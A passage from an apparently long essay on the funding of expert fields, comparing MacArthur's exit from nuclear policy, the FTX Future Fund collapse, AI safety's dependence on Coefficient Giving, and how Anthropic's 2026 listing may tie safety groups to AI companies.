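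ORS Impact also evaluated the final programme. For MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), it held 62 interviews with 68 people between December 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-two of the interviews were with grantees and 30 with outsiders such as nuclear experts and other funders. The evaluators also read grant reports and counted publications and events.

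All ten anchor organisations tried to raise new money, and nearly half found some. The evaluators scored this as "good progress", the top mark on their four-point scale. That seems generous, because more than half of the organisations had replaced nothing after up to three years of trying, and the evaluators did not say how much the others had raised. Most of the ten worried about whether they could carry on as before. A couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis, while another couple felt confident.

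More troubling, a few grantees reported that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of scarce funding and poor working conditions. This is their observation rather than a measured rate. But MacArthur was spending $5.5 million at the time to attract such newcomers, and some were leaving before its money had run out.

The field's older leaders had been in place for decades, and newcomers struggled to establish themselves. The field had a long-serving core like the one Taylor described, but it seems to have lacked a way for younger people to stay long enough to take over. A lull makes this worse, because organisations that cut their budgets usually protect their senior staff.

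The evaluation is a limited guide to what followed. MacArthur commissioned it, and the grantees had reasons to be polite about a foundation that was still paying them. The interviews also ended in July 2024, only months after the last grants, when many groups probably still had grant money left.

### Who pays now

The main attempt to rebuild came in April 2025, when Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview, the charity Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor promised up to $10.2 million over two years (*New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). Carnegie, now the largest private funder of nuclear work, pledged up to $4 million of this. The remaining $6.2 million comes to about $3 million a year, a fifth of what MacArthur used to give. Some of these donors were already funding nuclear work,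 so the amount of new money is smaller still.

The consortium's first round drew nearly 500 applications. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that twelve projects received a total of $5.44 million in January 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the total for promising proposals at more than $68 million, so the consortium could fund only about 8 per cent of that amount. A Swedish foundation has since joined, and the consortium opened a second call in April 2026.

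On the same January day, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) named twenty recipients. Eight of the grants, worth just under $3 million, were Carnegie's share of the consortium's awards. The two announcements total about $10.7 million when the shared grants are counted only once. U.S. Pugwash received $500,000, far more than its leaders in the 1960s could have expected.

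Nobody seems to have published a field-wide total for any year since 2021 that is comparable with the earlier series. In May 2024 Todd estimated $30 million a year, down from $50 million, but this is a round number and may be little more than the old total minus MacArthur's funding. It does suggest that new funding had not replaced the losses by then, and the consortium's $5 million a year is too small to have closed the gap since.

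The new money is also less flexible. MacArthur gave multi-year grants that an organisation could spend on rent, salaries or anything else it needed. The consortium mostly pays for defined projects, such as a study of how inspectors might detect nuclear warheads in orbit, and many of its grants went to universities and large think tanks. This shift favours experts with academic posts, who needed the help least. A professor at MIT or Wisconsin can use a project grant to hire a researcher, but such a grant does little for a small advocacy group that has lost a quarter of its general income.

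### Was there a brain drain?

Toma had "very high confidence" that MacArthur's exit would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible brain drain. Founders Pledge asked her to write the report because she knew the field as well as anyone. But her job was to encourage giving to peace and security, and her report was an appeal to new donors as much as a forecast.

Most of the well-known organisations have survived. The Arms Control Association was still publishing its magazine in December 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of MacArthur's largest grantees, had called the exit "a big blow", but it still published a *2025 Impact Report* (2026), which opens with a letter from a new chief executive, Christine Wormuth. Ploughshares, another longstanding nuclear funder, was still raising money in November 2026 with its appeal *Forty-five years of building a safer world* (2026). Two campaign groups,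 Global Zero and Beyond the Bomb, were about to merge when Toma wrote, though she did not attribute this to MacArthur's exit. Small groups are the most likely to have closed unnoticed.

The organisations that survived may still have lost people, but there is little evidence on this. Persbo and Seyle described a shortage of new ideas and new people in 2025, and Carnegie said that investment in the next generation of experts had dwindled. Both had a consortium to promote, and neither counted the people working in the field. The 500 applications suggest that plenty of people still wanted to work on nuclear risk. However, many may have applied because they were short of money, and the call was open to researchers worldwide.

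Experts who left non-profits now have fewer opportunities to take their knowledge into government. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) describes a loss of trained personnel and working relationships on the government side as well, though MacArthur did not cause that loss.

Toma herself thought that donors sometimes keep weak organisations on "philanthropic life-support" and that a few groups should merge or close. A minority of the experts whom the charity adviser SoGive consulted in 2020 thought that MacArthur's exit might make room for new approaches. But funding cuts do not specifically remove bad ideas. If the grantees' observations are typical, this one disproportionately pushed out the newest arrivals, who were the most likely to bring new ideas.

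On present evidence, Toma was right that the field was losing experts but probably wrong about how many. A "massive" loss would mean that a large share of them had gone, and these institutions could hardly have carried on as they have after losing so many. Whether the loss is "irreversible" is harder to judge this soon. If it fell mainly on people in their twenties and thirties, the effects will show when the leaders of the past few decades retire, and some of those leaders have been in post since the Cold War.

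## The collapse of the FTX Future Fund and AI safety's reliance on one large funder

AI safety researchers who relied on the FTX Future Fund had about a week's notice, compared with the three years MacArthur gave the nuclear groups. The fund gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose fortune was at one point estimated at more than $22 billion. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them worry about AI. The fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, in its first year (Kahn, 2022, *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*).

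### A hundred grantmakers and one source of money

In June the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Only 76 of these, worth $20 million, were for AI. The fund had given more to biosecurity and to groups that promote effective altruism. Its AI grants included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant from a language model, and $1.5 million for the Cornell mathematician Lionel Levine to study alignment theory with students and collaborators. Other grants each supported one person, including $37,500 for Thomas Kwa's research on AI safety. By September the fund had awarded $160 million across all its causes.

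The fund made 60 of its 76 AI grants through an experiment with "regrantors". It gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars and let them propose recipients, usually approving their choices within 72 hours. Few funders have spread their decisions among so many people, but all the money came from one businessman's companies, so the regrantors' independence did not protect the program when those companies failed.

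The fund's staff resigned on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honour many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

Charities also risked losing FTX money they had already received. American law lets a bankrupt company's estate demand back some payments from the 90 days before the filing, and gifts from the two years before it if the company was insolvent or defrauding its creditors at the time. The estate's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, which quotes the findings of an examiner the bankruptcy court appointed in 2024. They pursued the largest donations first and decided that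 the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth. They recovered about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court.

These figures cover all of FTX's charity, and AI safety groups account for only part of them. In an October 2023 court filing, the estate asked for information about $6.5 million that FTX had given to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. Some people with grants of less than $50,000 received demand letters too. For two years, a cautious grantee had to treat unspent grant money as money it might have to return. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024, as *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains, though recipients outside the United States may have faced claims for longer.

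### Who filled the gap

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, was the obvious funder to step in, but its available assets lost almost half their value during 2022, according to Berger in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Technology shares fell in the same year as cryptocurrencies, so the field's two big donors lost much of their money at the same time, even though they had made it in different industries.

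In November Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. The pause lasted a month or two, and Open Philanthropy then set a higher standard for grants. It ranked its grants from the previous 18 months and estimated that only about 55 per cent of the money would have met the new standard. It attributed the change to the loss of other donors, the fall in its own assets and the growing number of good applicants.

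Future Fund grantees could apply to Open Philanthropy for replacement money, but it judged them by the same standard as everyone else and warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction. It spent $753,162 to help individual grantees change their career plans. Open Philanthropy lists its grants to the organisations it rescued among its other grants, so the full cost of the rescue is hard to work out.

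The known losses are few and mostly small. Some researchers had to abandon their PhDs, according to a news report summarized in Longterm Wiki's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*. Longview's nuclear programme lost almost all of its planned budget. The Lightcone Offices, a workspace that 500 to 600 people had used, closed in March 2023, partly because its managers wanted to rethink their ties to the wider movement. These accounts would not include people who lost a first grant and quietly took another job.

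On the whole, the field absorbed the loss well. Open Philanthropy's giving across all its causes rose from roughly $400 million in 2021 to over $650 million in 2022. A year later, Berger put it at more than $750 million. Open Philanthropy could give more even as its assets halved because it had been spending only a small part of them. In early 2023, it was planning to spend its money for long-term risks over at least 20 years.

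The field was also lucky in its timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the resignations, and public interest in AI soared. AI safety lost the FTX Future Fund at the start of a boom and kept Open Philanthropy, so its survival is weak evidence about what would happen if it lost Open Philanthropy when interest was low. The rescue also left the survivors more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

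### The split in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's AI commitments have since grown from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 total, and committed $352 million in August alone. One recent grant, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, matches the total the Future Fund had awarded by September 2022.

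The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of public figures and best guesses, allows a comparison with other private funders.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B | 2025: published grants from two of its funds |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M | Mostly other donors' money, given on Longview's advice; 2026 extrapolates from the first half |
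| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A guess based on $130M granted so far |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M | 2026: its stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M | All causes; about $29M of the 2025 money was for AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Academic research; 2026 is an estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M | A new fund with several backers |
| Four smaller funds | about $19M | about $23M | Two have a single figure, used here for both years |

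On these numbers, Coefficient provided about 72 per cent of the private money for AI safety in 2025 and will provide about 56 per cent in 2026. MacArthur provided about a third of nuclear funding in a normal year. Dividing one by the sum of the squared funding shares gives the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. AI safety had the equivalent of 1.8 such funders in 2025 and has 2.7 in 2026.

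The improvement depends heavily on two uncertain rows, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so an AI crash would shrink its budget. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share for 2026 rises to 65 per cent. Some funders also draw on the same fortunes. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he and Moskovitz are both early backers of Lightcone Commons. The table counts some money twice because funders give to one another.

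Other published shares differ because they count different things. Coefficient's figure of $351 million for 2025 covers technical safety, security and field-building, while the bulletin's $400 million is a sum of grant listings. For 2024, Longterm Wiki's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists only $63.6 million for Coefficient, well under half of what Coefficient reports. That figure makes the field look much less concentrated than it was.

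Estimates of the whole field's funding also vary. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which Coefficient's $168 million would be 22 to 37 per cent. The field-wide estimate probably includes policy work and other grants that the $168 million leaves out.

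Government grants have been small beside these sums. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for AI safety research in 2023, with Open Philanthropy as a partner. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million, some of it from companies and charities. These totals exclude what governments spend on employing safety researchers directly. That spending could matter a good deal in a funding lull, since government budgets do not depend on the price of technology shares.

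According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, AI's rising prominence has not yet brought in much safety funding from newly concerned donors. This may be mildly reassuring, because donors who cared about AI risk before it was fashionable are less likely to leave when public interest fades.

### What dependence means for a grantee

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* lists a single three-year grant of $28.7 million from Coefficient in September 2025. If that grant is part of the total, the other supporters may have contributed as little as a twentieth of the money.

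One programme officer's judgement can decide whether a group in this position survives or closes. Coefficient has cut its procedures, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. Applicants benefit from this speed, but fewer colleagues can catch a mistake.

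Grantees also adjust their plans to suit the funder. Some ask in strategy meetings what Coefficient would think of an idea. The effect is hard to measure because there is no record of the proposals that nobody submits, and it may do little harm while Coefficient's judgement is good. It could matter more in a lull, because a field has fewer alternatives to try when its plans stop working if all its organisations chose the plans one funder preferred.

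A donor can stop funding a subject without running short of money. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, dropped a handful of small topics that made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants. It also declined to fund research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Moskovitz said each topic took attention and energy, including the energy needed to defend it. By October 2025 Good Ventures was willing to consider funding research on AI moral status again, but the researchers had been looking for other support for over a year.

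Other funders could not easily replace Coefficient. The other private funders in the table gave about $154 million in 2025 and would have had to more than triple that to make up for its loss. The largest grantees are also getting bigger. Coefficient staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Multi-year grants give an organisation time to react if its funder leaves, but they also pay for a staff that no other current donor is likely to support at the same level.

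### One large funder or several

Coefficient agrees that the field relies on it too much. Its October 2025 post gives four reasons for wanting other funders. Good Ventures turns down some promising work, such as work by certain conservative policy groups. Policy organisations are more persuasive when their money comes from donors who suit their politics or region. Independent funders can also correct Coefficient's mistakes, and it admits that it was slow to see how much AI progress had raised the value of technical safety research. Finally, it thinks the field is still too small for the risk.

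Many of Coefficient's best grantees want no single funder to supply more than half of their income. A group at that limit can accept another dollar from Good Ventures for each extra dollar it raises elsewhere. Partly for this reason, Coefficient says it can usually offer outside donors opportunities that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next-best AI safety grant. Coefficient made this claim in an invitation to donors and has not published the calculation.

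Donors who accept the invitation get grant recommendations from Coefficient's staff, which adds a new source of money but leaves the same people deciding where it goes. The Future Fund had many people choosing grants but only one source of money. If most donors took Coefficient's advice, the field would survive the loss of Moskovitz's fortune better than it would now, but its funding would still reflect Coefficient's blind spots.

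Coefficient has also taken steps to protect its independence. Manifund, a grantmaking platform that keeps an updated version of the bulletin, reports that Coefficient invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and announced in October 2026 that it would by default give its stakes to the Against Malaria Foundation. Its policy grants should therefore bring it no financial gain.

Some advisers to wealthy donors argue for several funders of similar size, and would rather have two Coefficients than one twice as large. If a scandal hit one, the other could keep making grants, and a grantee that one had misjudged could apply to the other. Separate funders could also specialise, since a $100,000 grant to a new project and a $100 million grant to an established one need different checks. People who advise donors for a living would benefit from having several large funders, but the argument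 doesn't depend on their motives.

They also doubt that any large funder can more than double its giving in a year, which would leave new donations unspent. Coefficient's AI commitments are set to nearly triple in 2026, which weakens this argument. They may still be right about what happens next, since Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its work.

The shortage of staff also weakens the case for new funders. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruitment post, Coefficient's AI team says that it expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year and that it often hires fewer people than planned. If skilled grantmakers are this scarce, a rival foundation would mostly hire them away from Coefficient, giving the field a second funder but little extra grantmaking capacity.

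A commenter who has made grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was unconvinced. The fund's temporary grantmakers distribute millions of dollars in a month or two of work, and the commenter could name five good organisations that could each use another $10 million. A member of Coefficient's team declined to discuss particular groups, but replied that a good organisation can still be short of money because it wants a wider range of donors, or because Coefficient's staff have no time to review it again soon. The team's new hires would probably spend most of their time on strategy and on finding founders for projects nobody has yet proposed. Both can be right, because creating organisations from nothing takes a lot of expertise, while giving more to established ones takes little. New funders could therefore begin with established groups.

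Several funders also need to coordinate, which takes time, or two may unknowingly pay for the same work. A more serious objection to having several funders is that a harmful project needs only one willing backer. If each funder has a 5 per cent chance of mistakenly approving a particular dangerous project, and they decide independently, the chance that it gets money is 5 per cent with one funder, 23 per cent with five and 54 per cent with fifteen. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it is a concern in AI safety because research meant to reduce a danger can increase it.

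The same arithmetic helps good projects. If each funder wrongly rejects a good project 40 per cent of the time, five independent funders will all reject it only about 1 per cent of the time. Real funders talk to one another, so both effects would be smaller. Sharing warnings about dangerous proposals would lower the risk that one gets funded, without requiring funders to agree on other proposals. The curse is therefore a poor argument against having four or five funders, though it is a good one against having fifty.

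AI safety expert networks would clearly be more likely to last with four or five large funders than with one, provided the funders' money came from different sources. On present trends it may not, because the most likely new donors on Coefficient's scale are the founders and staff of AI companies.

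## Anthropic's stock-market listing and the field's ties to AI companies

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Trading began on 19 November. With a private sale to seven technology companies, the listing raised about $119.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). It also made Anthropic's founders and many of its staff rich enough to become AI safety's main donors, if they want to. Former OpenAI researchers set up the company in 2021, partly out of concern about safety, and its staff still mix with the people who run safety non-profits. In February 2026 nearly 30 of them registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco. That was more than twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab together, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees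 say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

### What the founders and staff have promised

The seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion in total at the offer price. In its filing with the American regulator, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Canelakes (2026) writes in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that they are not legally binding and that the founders have not decided when or to whom they will give. The founders can probably start selling or giving away some of their shares in about May 2027, but may have to hold the rest until that November.

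Anthropic itself has put 5 per cent of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. Its board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value. Staff are a third source, and about half of them take part in a scheme under which Anthropic matches gifts of shares. The match is three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. The news site TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that Anthropic's match would add $53 billion, at a price of $95 a share. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, so the average participant has pledged close to $9 million. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

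All these sums depend on the share price. Each $1 rise in the price adds about $1.35 billion to the founders' pledge. The price fell from $97.17 at the end of the first day to $87.64 two trading days later, which cut the pledge by about $13 billion, roughly seven times the private funding expected for AI safety in all of 2026.

Little of the promised money has any stated connection to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions that the company's fund could make large donations to traditional non-profits and direct payments to specific populations, perhaps workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic keeps its own safety research inside the company because the work also has commercial value. Its other recent gifts include $50 million for non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area and $150 million for a fellowship that helps non-profits use AI. The nearest it has come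 to supporting outside safety work is $40 million for Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and Canelakes counts that as policy spending rather than charity.

The founders may also have other priorities. According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), the chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the pledge mainly as a response to the concentration of wealth. But even a small fraction of their giving would be a lot for this field. If the founders gave away $112 billion evenly over twenty years and a tenth went to AI safety, the field would gain $560 million a year, about half of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

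The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has a fortune of similar size. It owns roughly a quarter of the company, a stake worth about $220 billion at the spring 2026 valuation of $850 billion. It may give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, about 0.1 per cent of the stake's value.

### From one donor to one industry

Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff could end AI safety's dependence on one donor. If 100 of them gave equal amounts totaling $1.8 billion a year, they would double the private funding expected for 2026. The field would then have the equivalent of about ten equal-sized funders, compared with 2.7 in 2026. But all 100 people would be giving away shares in the same company. If they and the OpenAI Foundation count as a single source, because the wealth of both depends on the value of AI companies, the figure is 2.4, slightly lower than it is now.

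Even the field's current main donors have ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, and a spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That addresses the suspicion that they might favour Anthropic for their own gain, but because they have not named the non-profit, it is unclear how far the charitable money they oversee depends on Anthropic's success.

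Anthropic's money is sounder than FTX's in that nobody could claw back gifts of honestly earned shares, even if the whole industry collapsed, as Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project at the biosecurity group SecureBio, pointed out. A charity that sold such shares promptly would keep the proceeds, but if it held them, their value would depend on how Anthropic fared, and the charity would have a financial interest in a company it might want to criticise.

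Donors from AI companies may also favour certain kinds of safety work. One user of the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that these donors would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer expected groups that test models or do alignment research to benefit most, and little money to go to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests. Elmore has a stake in the dispute, and a funder could have other reasons to turn PauseAI down. But such accusations will be harder to dismiss if Anthropic's shareholders come to fund much of the field.

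Anthropic's founders could give 98 per cent of their original shares to safety groups and still help to run a company that those groups evaluate. Through a special share, the founders will together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and each founder needs to keep only 2 per cent of his or her original shares to have a say in how to cast those votes. The founders do not have complete control, because a separate trust can appoint most of the board.

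How much this matters depends on who chooses the grants. If several thousand employees chose for themselves, some would probably fund people Coefficient had rejected, including critics of their employer. But busy employees might let Coefficient or another adviser decide, or leave the money for years in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no deadline for giving it away.

### Who refuses company money

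Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its safety policy. The version it announced in February 2026 recommends that independent bodies review companies' safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, led work on that version. He noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might do the reviewing.

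METR, a non-profit that tests what frontier models can do and reviews companies' risk assessments, has the strictest funding rules of the main safety groups. It was once open to gifts from company employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding, according to *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. In March 2026 it told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was stricter still. Its donation page, *Why donate?*, now rules out gifts "by or at the direction of" any frontier company employee. This includes gifts that an employee recommends through a donor-advised fund, which is how many Anthropic staff are likely to give.

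Other groups are less strict about industry funding. Epoch AI gets most of its income from grants and donations but also takes money from large AI companies, including Google, according to its *Support us* page. It built a well-known mathematics test for AI in partnership with OpenAI. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from staff at frontier AI companies. By contrast, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, accepts no money from frontier companies or their employees, though Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

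A group that lacks a policy may still be willing to criticise a frontier company. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff while it races to build AI that can improve itself. The Center also complained that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

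The signatories included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution. Irving signed despite Resolution's $160 million grant from Coefficient, a funder with historical ties to Anthropic. But all of them signed before the new fortunes could reach their organisations. A harder test of independence will come when a director has to decide whether to sign something similar in 2028, knowing that Anthropic shareholders pay a third of the organisation's salaries.

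Refusing the money is expensive for METR. Barnes wrote that METR was short of researchers partly because it lacked the funds to compete with the high pay AI companies were offering. In August 2026 Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). METR has also cut itself off from what may become the largest group of donors who understand its work. If every evaluator did the same, the groups that most need to be independent of the companies would also rely most on Coefficient.

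Accepting the money also has a drawback, because outsiders already doubt the field's independence. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the conservative Washington Examiner, presented organisations that warn about AI as fronts for Anthropic's friends. Pugwash's critics used to say something similar about its Soviet members. Pugwash could answer that academies in many countries paid for it, but a field that depended on AI shares for funding would have a weaker reply.

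### Safety researchers on the payroll

Jobs as well as donations tie the field to AI companies. The companies do not routinely publish how many safety researchers they employ, so the share of the field's technical researchers who work for them is uncertain. That share also depends on whether the count includes people who protect models from theft or train them to refuse dangerous requests.

Some of the field's senior people have moved to AI companies. Joe Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy in 2019 and led its research on how dangerous advanced AI might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he would help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Karnofsky had made the same move before him. In his new position, Carlsmith can influence what a widely used model is like, whereas at a foundation he could only pay others to study the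 question.

Researchers inside a company can also work on its newest models before anyone outside sees them, and with far more computing power than a non-profit could buy. For people who think that today's companies will build very powerful AI whatever anyone else does, this is a strong reason to join one. They can point to Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticises Anthropic but said in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that its safety culture was relatively strong, though still inadequate.

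But an AI company decides which of its safety research continues. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024. Within days OpenAI dissolved the ten-month-old team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

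More staff left OpenAI. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, told Fortune that the number of people working on long-term AI safety at the company had fallen from about 30 to about 16. That October OpenAI disbanded another team, which had studied whether the company and the world were ready for much more capable AI.

The Superalignment team's knowledge outlasted the team. The team had already published part of its work, and Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May to lead similar research, followed by some former colleagues. But the researchers could move so easily because a rival company was growing fast and wanted them. During an industry slowdown, safety researchers who lose their jobs at one company may find other companies cutting staff too.

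Shares can also make it costly to speak out. OpenAI's exit terms let it cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to promise never to criticise the company. After Vox reported this in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never enforced them. Shares can affect people who stay, too, because an employee with several million dollars in company stock has a reason to hope the company is right about its own safety. Amodei has reportedly worried about this. According to Fore, Anthropic has begun to ask job candidates how they would feel if it gave up AI for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. An interview question can screen out a few people who care mostly about money, but others will learn what answer to give.

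The listing may add to the pressure on the company's managers. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public good against profit. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said this gives Anthropic wide freedom in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expected the real test to come when serving the public became costly. Safety research would probably survive that test if it helps sell products, but it would be more vulnerable if it mainly gives reasons to delay them.

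### What insiders can do together

Company staff have some power because their employers need them. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. Few outside groups could assemble so many people who build the technology. OpenAI's employees also went against their bosses' politics in their 2026 political donations, which matched those of Anthropic's staff, according to *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026).

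An insider who resigns can also attract attention that an outsider would not get. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described in *AISN #81* how public interest in the danger rose sharply over the next few days, and how chief executives of frontier companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. However, each person can draw attention this way only once, and the company's safety work then has one fewer sceptic.

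The July letter's effect is unclear. The chief executives' calls came within two months of it, but they may have had their own reasons, including public pressure and a wish to bind their competitors. Their agreement also makes the letter a weak test of the staff's independence, since signing probably carried little risk if the signatories' bosses were moving towards the same view. A letter asking one company to give up a profitable model would be a stronger test, as would one written during a lull, when companies could replace the signatories more easily.

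### Can outsiders depend on access and stay critical?

METR does not accept money from AI companies, but it depends on their help. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it free access to models. Some companies also show it confidential information, which it must protect. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, the strictest of which keeps information from most of its staff. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could stop cooperating, and METR would then know much less.

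So far this has not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic. In October 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models had been low in July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's access also let it see examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version and that outsiders could not have seen. These gave it a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the published evidence would have done.

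The review is good evidence that a group can rely on a company for access and still criticise it. Anthropic also deserves some credit for giving METR access again after the group's October 2025 review of an earlier risk report. But METR is unusual in taking no money from frontier companies or their employees, so its example is weak evidence about groups that do. METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, and a finding that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell would strain the relationship far more.

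Some Cold War scientists faced a similar problem because they advised the governments whose weapons they wanted to limit, and it silenced the British Atomic Scientists' Association. Governments could also punish advisers who disagreed. In 1949 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked his security clearance, which ended his career as a government adviser.

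Oppenheimer nevertheless remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study for another twelve years. The government could cut off his access to secrets, but it did not pay his salary. A safety researcher at a frontier company can lose access, income and computing power on the same day, and few have a permanent academic post to return to. From spring 2027, many of the safety researchers at Anthropic may have enough money to manage without such a post.

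## The Future of Humanity Institute: an academic home that closed

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford was a well-known academic home for AI safety for almost two decades. It studied the largest dangers and opportunities facing humanity, and from about 2011 it worked increasingly on AI. Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024. FHI still had money during its decline, and governments and AI companies were taking its subject more seriously than ever.

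### A three-year project

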